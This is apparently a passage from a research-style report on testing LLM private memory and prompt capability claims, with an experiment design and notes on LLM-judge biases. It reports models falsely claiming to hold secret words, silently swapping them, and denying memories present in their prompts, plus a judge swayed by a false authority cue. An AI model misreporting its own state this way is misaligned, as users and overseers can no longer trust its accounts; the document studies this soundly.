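Private working memory is information that a model keeps between turns but that does not appear in the visible conversation. A quiz host needs it to remember an answer, and a negotiator to remember the lowest price they would accept. A store of facts about users may not provide it, because the software may save only what the user and the model have said openly.

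A product can have any one of these without the others. "You remember" could mean any of the three, so a tester first has to decide which kind of memory the description refers to.

### A number from one to ten

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model was holding a secret number without having to see the number themselves. They told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not reveal it. After a reply saying that the model had thought of one, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate runs they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 runs for each number.

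Suppose the model picks a number before the question arrives, keeps it and answers honestly. It may prefer some numbers, so let p(i) be the chance that it picks i. It says yes to "is it i?" exactly when it has picked i, so:

chance of "yes" to i = p(i)

The model always picks exactly one number from the range, which means that:

p(1) + p(2) + … + p(10) = 1

The chances of "yes" must therefore also sum to 1, even if the model prefers some numbers to others. For example, a model that picks 7 in 60% of runs, 3 in 30% and 5 in 10% would say yes to the questions about those numbers at those rates and never to the others.

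Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05, so they almost always answered no, whichever number they were asked about. The table shows the other six.

| Model | Sum of the "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

The sums for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, but that doesn't prove the models held a number. A model that holds no number and says yes at random to one question in ten would also have a sum of 1. So would a model that always says yes to 7 and no to everything else. GPT-4o partly fit this second pattern, saying yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs.

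Changing the range exposes this kind of coincidence, because a model that holds one number must have a sum of 1 for every range. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the number was between 1 and 3, 0.92 for 1 to 7, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. When the only options were 1 and 2, it answered no to both every time, for a sum of 0.

A sum far from 1 is stronger evidence, but it could mean either that the model held no fixed number or that it did not answer honestly. A model might say no to avoid giving the number away, since the instructions told it to keep the number to itself. The researchers also appear to have supplied the reply "I've thought of an integer" as a fixed line, so even a reasoning model had no turn of its own in which to choose a number.

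### Contradictions in a yes-or-no game

In another game, Huang and colleagues told the model to think of an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as "Is it heavier than a cat?" They had a list of 60 objects, ranked by properties such as weight and hardness. If no object on the list fitted all the replies, the model had contradicted itself, for example by describing something heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after an average of 41 questions. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 27 of its 200 games without a contradiction.

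Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to a lack of memory. A host with a fixed object only has to compare it with the one in the question, but without one it has to keep each reply consistent with all the earlier replies, which gets harder as the game goes on.

Their control suggests that many of the contradictions had another cause. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every question and put the correct rankings in its system prompt, it had nothing to remember but still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Small errors add up over 250 questions. Someone who gets one comparison in 200 wrong has only about a 29% chance of answering all 250 correctly.

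A game without contradictions does not prove that the model had a secret word in mind. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of Twenty Questions in which the model loses as soon as it contradicts itself. The player sometimes tries to catch it by asking questions whose answers are already settled. A model with no secret word can still win by checking each reply against the transcript.

### Why one reply can't fit two secret words

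In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue from the design of the system instead of from scores. They ask whether a model whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can host a game of Hangman, in which a player guesses a secret word letter by letter.

Suppose the secret word is either "cat" or "cot". The player has found the first and last letters, so the board shows "c _ t", and now asks whether there is an A. The host has to say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "cot". But the visible conversation is identical in both cases, so the model says yes with the same probability, q, in both. Always answering correctly would require q to be 1 for "cat" and 0 for "cot", so no single value works for both words. A model that replied at random would be wrong half the time with either word.

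The host could write the word in the chat at the start, but then it would no longer be a secret. Baldelli and colleagues show more generally that a model limited to the visible conversation cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret undetermined and that every reply fits the secret chosen at the start.

Using a larger model or a better system prompt does not remove this limit. The sentence "you remember your secret word" is the same whether the word is "cat" or "cot", so it contains no information about which one the model chose.

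The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A model that always chose "planet" could host a consistent game without any memory, because it would choose "planet" again at every turn. This is plausible, since "planet" was the word that one of the models tested by Baldelli and colleagues chose most often. The theorem only rules out remembering a choice that could have been either word.

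### Splitting one conversation into branches

Baldelli and colleagues tested models by playing four turns of Hangman and then copying the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a different particular word, and the model had to answer yes or no. All five words fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed. A model that holds one word should say yes only to that word. The copies are separate, so the model can't use its answer in one to stay consistent in another.

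The researchers sorted the failures into four types:

- leakage, in which the model gives away the secret in the visible conversation before anyone asks it to;
- over-confirmation, in which it says yes to the revealed word and to at least one other;
- state substitution, in which it says no to the revealed word and yes to a different one;
- all denial, in which it says no to every word.

The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games of Hangman, as a percentage.

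| What the model had besides its prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| One of four existing memory systems (range) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model chose to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

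When the models had only the visible conversation, they nearly always failed. Their few successes don't require memory, since a model that often picks the same word will sometimes be consistent just by picking it again.

The four existing memory systems are the most relevant comparison for a capability description. They store and retrieve material from the conversation, such as the rules of the game and the letters guessed, but not a word the model has chosen privately. Their prompts also described the model as having memories to draw on, and one began by calling it "a helpful assistant with hierarchical long-term memory". With that prompt and a functioning memory store, the models passed between 0% and 14% of the time, about as often as with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The two conditions also differed in the text the software retrieved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the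 effect of the description, but there is no sign that the description helped.

The private notes were different because they contained the secret word. In one game, they recorded that the word was "planet", that it had six letters and that the player had five lives left. The notes came with their own instructions about using a private memory, but instructions alone could not have carried a freely chosen word from one turn to the next. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the hidden reasoning.

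Giving the model control over its notes made them less reliable. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of games when it chose when to update its notes, compared with 92% when the software made it update them after every turn. A product can therefore have a real memory that the model often fails to use.

The researchers also tested a more practical task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a trainee doctor asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time with only the visible conversation and 96% with notes updated after every turn. Qwen3 32B reached only 18% with the same kind of notes, but it often named the illness before the trainee asked, which a memory does not prevent.

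GPT-OSS 20B usually failed by denying every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often failed by confirming several different words in Hangman. A tester who asked about only one word could have mistaken the larger model's "yes" for memory. It made little difference whether the researchers split the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns. GPT-OSS 120B passed 8% to 18% of games without notes and 96% to 98% with them.

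### When hidden reasoning survives between turns

The theorem applies only if the model gets nothing beyond the visible conversation. Many reasoning models used to meet that condition because the software discarded their hidden reasoning after each turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes this design. A model could choose a word in its reasoning and lose access to it by the next message.

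The main companies have since changed their defaults:

- According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 can use its reasoning from all earlier turns, while earlier models use only the current turn's by default.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the Claude models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns. They include Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models.
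- Google's *Thought Signatures* describes the same behaviour from Gemini 3.5 Flash on, provided that the developer sends back the encrypted reasoning with each new message.

The proof of impossibility no longer applies when a product keeps the model's hidden reasoning available to it in later turns. The model can choose a word in that reasoning and refer back to it without the user seeing it. In a similar setup, Baldelli and colleagues gave models all their earlier reasoning, and the models passed 82% to 98% of Hangman games.

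Keeping the reasoning can make a large difference on other tasks too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official test software, which discarded its reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI changed both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and the company has an interest in showing its model at its best. Still, a real change to a model's memory can produce a gain of this kind.

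Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that removed this kind of memory from its coding assistant from 26 March to 10 April 2026. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software deleted all but the latest reasoning at every turn. Users complained that the assistant was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic had also lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort earlier in March, so the complaints may not all be due to the bug, though one would expect it to cause forgetfulness.

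Even with these defaults, a secret can disappear. Anthropic notes that a model may skip hidden reasoning when a request is simple, as "Think of a word" is. If the model doesn't write a word in its reasoning, the software has no word to keep. Changing models can also lose the secret. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the service leaves it out without an error message. A user who switched models mid-game would see an unbroken conversation, but the new model would have no access to the word.

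This may be why ChatGPT could still have trouble with such a game after OpenAI said that it keeps reasoning between turns. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five games in which ChatGPT had to keep a secret number while the user tried to guess it. In one game, ChatGPT replied that it had "forgotten" the number, but only after the user had spent the whole game guessing. Perhaps it never wrote a number down in its reasoning. Five games from one account on one day can't show how common the problem is. The proposed remedy is to have separate software store the number at the start, so that keeping it doesn't depend on whether the model reasons.

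### Remembering a user from one conversation to the next

A tester can check for memory between conversations with planted facts, as in the example of the simulator without a store. If she asks yes-or-no questions, she also needs similar facts that she never gave the model. For example, she could write 80 facts about a made-up user, such as the name of his boat and the colour of his front door, then pick 40 at random and mention them over several conversations. She would then start a new conversation for each of the 80 facts and ask, "Have I told you that my boat is the Marigold?" or the equivalent.

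A "yes" to a fact she mentioned is a hit. A "yes" to a fact she never mentioned is a false alarm. The simplest score is:

memory score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

She chose the 40 facts at random, so a model that is only guessing should answer yes equally often to both sets. Its score should be about 0, however often it answers yes.

| Invented system | Hits | False alarms | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
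| Real store | 36 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.85 |
| No store, told that it remembers the user | 34 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 0 |
| No store, told nothing about memory | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 |

If the tester had asked only about the facts she had mentioned, the model in the second row would seem to have 85% recall. The false alarms show that the description made the model more likely to claim a memory, but no better at distinguishing the facts she had mentioned from those she hadn't.

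She can also ask open questions, such as "What is my boat's name?" The answers are harder to guess, especially if she avoids popular names. If she never told the model the name, it should say so, and any specific name counts as a false alarm.

The test needs a new conversation because the model could otherwise read the facts in its context window. Even in a new conversation, anything left in the store from an earlier round can affect the result. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, ChatGPT's memory feature stayed on, so the later games could have drawn on the earlier ones even though each began in a new chat. A tester can avoid this by clearing the store or using a new account for each round.

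When the model misses a fact, the tester should check the memory store and the full prompt if she can. The software may never have saved the fact, or may have saved it but not put it in the prompt. In either case, the model could not have answered correctly. If the fact was in the prompt, the model failed to use it, and a better instruction might help.

### Recollections that the model makes up

Models readily describe choices they no longer have a record of. On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues started games of Hangman with ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). All three said they had a word and answered when asked whether it contained an A.

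Gemini's displayed summary of its hidden reasoning showed that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn but was working with "jungle" in the second, so it told the player that there was no A. Both words have six letters, so the player had no way to notice the change.

The researchers then asked each model whether the word was written anywhere it could see. All three said no, and ChatGPT described its earlier claim as role-play. These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question asked the models to be completely honest and to "please admit" that they didn't have the word if they couldn't see it. This wording strongly encouraged them to say no, so a model with the word in private notes might have given the same answer. Gemini's switch from "galaxy" to "jungle" is better evidence because it happened before anyone asked about memory.

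A made-up recollection can also be consistent. In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues used a mathematical trick like those stage mind-readers perform. They told the model to think of four numbers, repeat the sequence, move some numbers, set one aside and gradually remove the rest until one was left. They then asked for the number set aside and the last number left, which always match if the model follows the steps correctly.

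Models that answered without reasoning first gave matching numbers in 0% to 26% of 150 trials. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did so in all 150. But the researchers appear to have written the earlier replies themselves, including "I've got 4 numbers", so R1 had not chosen any numbers before the final question. It could have picked four then and worked through the whole trick before answering. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the reasoning models' success to writing out the steps, and don't count it as memory. R1 was therefore consistent when asked whether it remembered the number, even though it probably had no number in memory.

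Planted facts avoid this problem, because a model can't work them out from the rules of a trick.

### Denying a memory that is there

A model can also deny having a memory that is in its prompt. In August 2026, the developer of a home-made system with a memory store described one such case. This is a single anecdote, though the developer had kept the full text of every request to the model.

The user told the system that they had completed a course. The system replied that it hadn't known this and had no memory of earlier conversations. But the user had mentioned the course six days before, and the memory store had put that sentence in the prompt. About twenty hours later, the system brought up its retrieved memories without being asked. The user searched 88 requests that contained memories and found no other denial of this kind, although the search could have missed some.

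Several explanations fit, and one case can't decide between them. The model may have overlooked the memories, which were at the end of a long prompt. It may not have treated text inserted by software as its own memory, which is correct in a narrow sense, because the model itself keeps nothing between requests. Or it may have used a stock phrase from its training, since the user had ended the message by wondering whether it already knew. The user also considered deliberate concealment but thought it had the least support.

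Someone who relied on the system's own account would have concluded that it had no memory store. The user could tell that the denial was false only by reading the prompt.

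## How should an experiment on such a claim be designed and scored?

An experiment on a capability description has to switch the description and the real capability on and off separately, because testing only with both on mixes their effects. The tasks must be nearly impossible without the capability, and the scoring must give no credit for sounding capable. The tester has to decide how to interpret the result before seeing it.

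### Four versions of one product

Suppose a company sells a recipe assistant called Larder. Its system prompt includes the sentences "You have a persistent memory. You remember every user's kitchen, tastes and family." Larder has a memory store that keeps notes about each user between conversations. The company wants to know what those sentences in the prompt contribute.

The tester builds four versions of Larder from the same model: one with neither the store nor the description, one with only the store, one with only the description, and one with both. In the versions without the store, the software inserts equally long notes about kitchen equipment, so the model always has the same amount to read.

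She then invents 1,300 users. Each mentions one arbitrary fact while chatting about cooking, such as the name of a sourdough starter. Later, the user opens a new conversation and asks Larder for the fact. In another new conversation, the user only asks what to cook tonight, and the tester records whether the reply claims to remember the user. Every version gets every question. These are the invented results:

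| Version | Recalls the fact | Claims to remember the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 4% |
| Description only | 2% | 81% |
| Store only | 74% | 62% |
| Store and description | 83% | 90% |

The effect of the store is the average gain from adding it, with and without the description:

effect of store on recall = [(74 − 2) + (83 − 2)] ÷ 2 = 76.5 points

The effect of the description is the average gain from adding that instead:

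effect of description on recall = [(2 − 2) + (83 − 74)] ÷ 2 = 4.5 points

The average of 4.5 is misleading, because the description adds nothing without the store and 9 points with it. The interaction measures this difference:

interaction = (83 − 74) − (2 − 2) = 9 points

So the description gives Larder no memory, but it helps the model use the memory the store provides. Similarly, Orne's tranquilliser beat a placebo only when the doctors were enthusiastic. A tester who never combined the description with the store would have missed the gain.

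The description raises the rate of claims to remember by 77 percentage points without the store and by 28 with it, an interaction of −49. With the store alone, Larder already claims to remember 62% of users, so the description can't add another 77 points, and the negative interaction isn't evidence that the store weakens the description's effect. With the description alone, Larder claims to remember 81% of users but recalls 2% of the facts.

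If the model writes its own notes, the description might produce the 9-point gain by leading the model to save more facts or to make better use of the ones it saved. The tester can separate these effects by giving the same saved notes to both versions that have a store. Any gain must then come from how the model uses the notes. Replacing the description with a placebo prompt would then show whether the claim to have a memory matters or whether any similar text would have the same effect.

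The notes in the store-only version need a heading, such as "Notes from earlier conversations with this user", and that heading already describes the capability a little. The tester should use the same heading in both versions that have the store, so that the 9 points measure what the description adds beyond the heading.

The same design works for other capabilities if the tester can actually provide them. If the prompt tells the model it can correct its own errors, for example, the tester could turn on a program that runs the model's code and reports failures.

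### What to score

Recall of arbitrary facts is a good main outcome because a model without the notes can rarely guess them. A program can also mark the answers by looking for the expected name, so no grader has to judge how convincing a reply sounds. A reply such as "Of course I remember your kitchen!" scores zero because it only repeats what was in the prompt.

The marking program also needs checking. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same model output, changing only the rule for finding the answer, and the GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Larder's description may make replies longer and chattier, so a program could miss more correct answers in one version than in another. The tester should read a sample of rejected replies from all four versions.

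Customers rarely quiz an assistant about their sourdough, so a more realistic task is worth adding. A user who once mentioned a sesame allergy could ask for a noodle recipe, and a program could check the ingredients for sesame. But many noodle recipes contain no sesame anyway. If a version without memory gives a safe recipe 55% of the time, that is the baseline, and only a higher rate is evidence of memory.

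Whether a reply claims to remember the user is harder to score automatically, because a reply like "Back for more noodles?" implies a memory without mentioning one. Four versions and 1,300 users produce 5,200 replies, and testers often use an LLM judge to score that many.

### What LLM judges reward

A capability description can change the length, tone and vocabulary of a model's replies, and judges may react to all of these.

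The order in which a judge sees two answers affects newer judges less than older ones. İşcan cites a 2024 study in which one judge reversed its verdict 82.5% of the time when the two answers were swapped, and a stronger judge did so 46.3% of the time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed after a swap, beyond the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. They found 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

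Some current judges still favor answers based on their position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on answers from MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference for either position, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Flash also gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased.

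*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in the same Flash model. This result probably differs from that of Norman and colleagues because Soumik showed the judge two identical answers and let it declare a tie, whereas they used answers that differed. A judge can recognise identical answers as a tie and still favour one position when the choice is close.

Results on length also conflict. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found that LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but the answers being judged differed in quality as well as length, which could hide a preference for padding. Soumik had judges compare answers with expanded versions of the same answers, so the right verdict was a tie. On a scale from −1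 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

Lukassen and colleagues (2026) tested five judges, and all five marked down padded answers, even when the padded answer was better. A description that makes replies longer could therefore raise or lower Larder's grade, depending on the judge.

İşcan's judge gave half marks to the labels-only output, which is the clearest warning that judges may reward jargon. *JudgeProfile* (2026) links judges' preferences to many features of an answer. Knowing which answer was more technical predicted the verdict with 63.7% accuracy, and knowing which was more assertive predicted it with 64.9%. These are only associations, and the more technical answer may also have been better.

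Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. A model may copy the layout of a prompt with many headings, which could make these judges prefer its answers.

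Claims about how an answer was produced can also affect a judge's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes a judge that correctly rejected a faulty program, then accepted it once a false sign of authority was added. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests judges with cues that include a sentence saying the response "has been carefully revised". A model given a self-correction prompt may add such a sentence on its own.

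A judge that ignores all these cues could still judge poorly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims, some changing only the wording and others changing whether the claim went beyond its evidence. With settings that kept verdicts the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, seven judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were worst at noticing when a claim became more confident, such as when "may" was removed. This is a serious weakness here because the judge has to distinguish "you may have mentioned sesame" from "I remember your sesame allergy".

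### Hiding the condition from the grader

The grader should see the question, the correct fact and the reply, but never the system prompt or the name of the version. The tester labels the replies from all four versions with random numbers and shuffles them together. If the grader compares two replies at a time, the tester shows each pair in both orders and counts a win only when the grader prefers the same reply both times.

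Labels can change grades even when they are false. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to assess sets of rules for a story. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had chosen them. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that graders favoured certain labels without saying so in their visible messages, so a judge's explanation is a poor check for this bias.

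Removing labels isn't enough to prevent self-preference, because style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's unlabeled answers to 620 medical questions. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. In Chae and colleagues' study, the judges saw a selection of rules rather than prose, and removing the labels eliminated the self-preference. Familiar style is therefore a likely cause of the bias in the medical study.

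All four versions of Larder use the same model, so a grader's preference for that model's style would affect them all. It would still be safer to use another company's model as the grader. The greater danger is that phrases such as "as I remember" reveal which replies came from a version with the description. When marking recall, the tester can have a program extract the name of the sourdough starter and show the grader only that. She can't do this when marking claims to remember, because the grader has to mark those phrases.

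The tester can test the blinding by asking the grader to guess whether each reply came from a model that was told it has the capability. If half the replies came from that model, a grader who can't tell the difference will be right about 50% of the time. If the grader is right 85% of the time, the blinding has failed, and the tester should trust only scores that a program can check.

People should mark a sample as well. Raw agreement between the judge and these people can look better than it is. If 90% of replies make no claim to remember, a judge that always answers "no claim" will agree with them 90% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

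kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

### The same questions in every version

Some facts are harder to recall than others. If two versions get different questions, one may do better only because its questions were easier. Giving both the same questions removes this source of noise.

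Suppose the description had raised recall with the store by 3 points instead of 9, from 74% to 77%. Suppose also that, of the 1,300 questions, Larder had answered 117 correctly only with the description and 78 correctly only without it, with the same result either way on the other 1,105. The gain would be (117 − 78) ÷ 1,300, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.1. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 74% with 77% as if they came from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −0.3 to 6.3, and the gain would no longer be significant.

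*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" improvement because it requires no extra questions. It works whenever the two versions tend to do badly on the same questions.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

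Five answers to one question therefore give less information than one answer to each of five questions. Treating the five answers as independent makes the result look too precise, and so does treating several facts about the same user as independent. Miller found that the correct standard error can be over three times the usual one when questions come in related groups. Each of Larder's users has only one fact, to avoid this problem.

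The tester can also run one version of Larder twice and compare the results as if they came from two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test like this. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 3-point gain with the description is weak evidence that the description helped.

### Several wordings

The experiment should also test several wordings of the description, since small changes in format can move a model's score. The tester could write five versions, each with a matching placebo prompt, and report the gain for each pair. Gains of 12, 11, 9, 8 and 5 points average 9, and so do gains of 41, 2, 1, 1 and 0, but only the first set supports a conclusion about descriptions of this kind. In the second set, nearly all the gain comes from one version, which the tester should check for a hidden instruction.

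### How many questions?

With the same questions in both versions, only the ones whose answers differ affect the comparison. Miller's formula for the number of questions then simplifies, for small gains and one answer per question, to roughly:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of questions that differ ÷ gain²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless description would produce a significant result about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a description with a true gain of the chosen size would produce a significant result four times in five.

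If answers differ on 15% of questions and the smallest gain worth detecting is 3 points:

number of questions = 2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,300

Detecting a 9-point gain would take about 145 questions, and detecting a 1.5-point gain about 5,200. These figures assume that the answers differ on 15% of questions, a rate the tester has to estimate from a pilot. If the answers differ twice as often, the tester needs twice as many questions.

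Detecting an interaction usually takes more questions than detecting a simple gain, because an interaction combines the noise from two comparisons. If both comparisons are equally noisy and unrelated, detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 2,600 questions. Larder's interaction would take fewer, because the versions without a store get almost everything wrong and so add little noise.

### Many comparisons and a plan made in advance

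Testing many comparisons makes a false positive likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. An experiment with five wordings and two outcomes has 10 comparisons, and breaking the results down by type of fact raises that to at least 20.

The Holm correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. Suppose that three comparisons give p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, and it is. The next must be below 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025, and it isn't, so the procedure stops there. Only the first comparison counts as significant, even though all three p-values were below 0.05. Soumik tested 20 combinations of a judge and a method for reducing bias. Five seemed significant at first, and no more than three remained significant after this correction.

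A written plan helps even more. For Larder, the tester could name recall with the store as the main comparison and specify the number of questions, the smallest gain of interest, the marking rule and how to treat unreadable replies. She can still explore other results, as long as she says she found them by exploring. İşcan published a plan in a public version-control system before collecting data, and recommends that anyone repeating the study also get a timestamp from an outside service.

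### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose the tester had used 200 questions and found a gain of 1 point, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to +6.4. The gain isn't significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the description helps by 6 points or hurts by 4.

An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, such as 3 points either way. She then tests two hypotheses, that the description helps by at least 3 points and that it harms by at least 3. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she may conclude that the effect is smaller than 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With 1,300 questions and a gain of 0.8 points, that interval would run from about −1.0 to +2.6, so the result would pass.

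The formula for planning an equivalence test is slightly different:

number of questions = (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of questions that differ ÷ margin²

If answers differ on 15% of questions and the margin is 3 points, the formula gives about 1,430 questions. Singh's published tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28. Because both tests have to succeed, Singh's numbers give about 60% power rather than the stated 80% if the true difference is zero.

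The equivalence margin has to be based on what matters in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gaps of interest were 30 to 48 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against choosing the margin from the data afterwards. Such a margin can rule out large effects, but it doesn't establish equivalence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

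Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, with more than 11,000 paired trials, was large enough for this to happen. An equivalence test is useful there too, because it can show that a real effect is well within the equivalence margin.

An average score can also stay the same when individual answers change. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model scored the same as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. A description could likewise make Larder better at remembering allergies and worse at remembering names, with no change in total recall.

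### What each pattern of results permits

The table gives invented recall scores for seven possible outcomes. We assume that the differences between cells are statistically reliable and that an equivalence test supports any finding of "no effect".

| Neither | Description only | Store only | Both | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% | The store provides the memory. The description adds nothing to recall, however much it changes what Larder claims. |
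| 2% | 2% | 74% | 83% | The store provides the memory, and the description helps the model use it. |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 80% | The gain is real but appears only with the description. The model largely ignores its notes without it, so the product needs both. |
| 2% | 2% | 80% | 65% | The description makes recall worse. The model may be inventing facts instead of reading its notes. |
| 2% | 30% | 80% | 82% | Something is wrong. The description contains no facts, so the tester should look for leaked notes, guessable answers or a marking error. |
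| 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | The store isn't working. The tester should check whether the software saved the facts and put them in the prompt. |
| 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | The test can't measure memory, because the model can get the facts without the store. |

The result in the third row would justify keeping the description, unless a placebo prompt containing only "Use the notes below to answer" works just as well.

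### What the design cannot settle

A ceiling effect can hide what the description does, for example if the store-only version already recalls 98% of facts. The tester can make the task harder by giving each user 200 saved facts instead of one, so that the software and the model must find the right one. Whether the description would help on an even harder task remains unknown.

The result also applies only to the version of Larder she tested. Next month the company may replace the model with one that reads its notes without encouragement, and the 9-point gain could disappear. A new version of the judge could change the scores even if Larder stayed the same. Lukassen and colleagues say their results describe the models of October 2026 and that the tests need repeating on later ones. The tester should record the exact versions and keep the questions private for a later rerun. If the old model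 is no longer available by then, she can't tell whether the new model or a mistake in the original study caused a different result.

The design is weakest for abilities that nobody knows how to supply or check. For memory, the store-only version shows that the recall test can detect a memory when one is present. For "you have good judgement", a tester could collect difficult decisions, but experts may disagree about the right answers. For "you feel that you are the same from one conversation to the next", no one knows how to switch the feeling on or what score would show it was there. The tester could count how often the model claims the feeling with and without the description, but she would have no equivalent of the recall score to compare those claims with.
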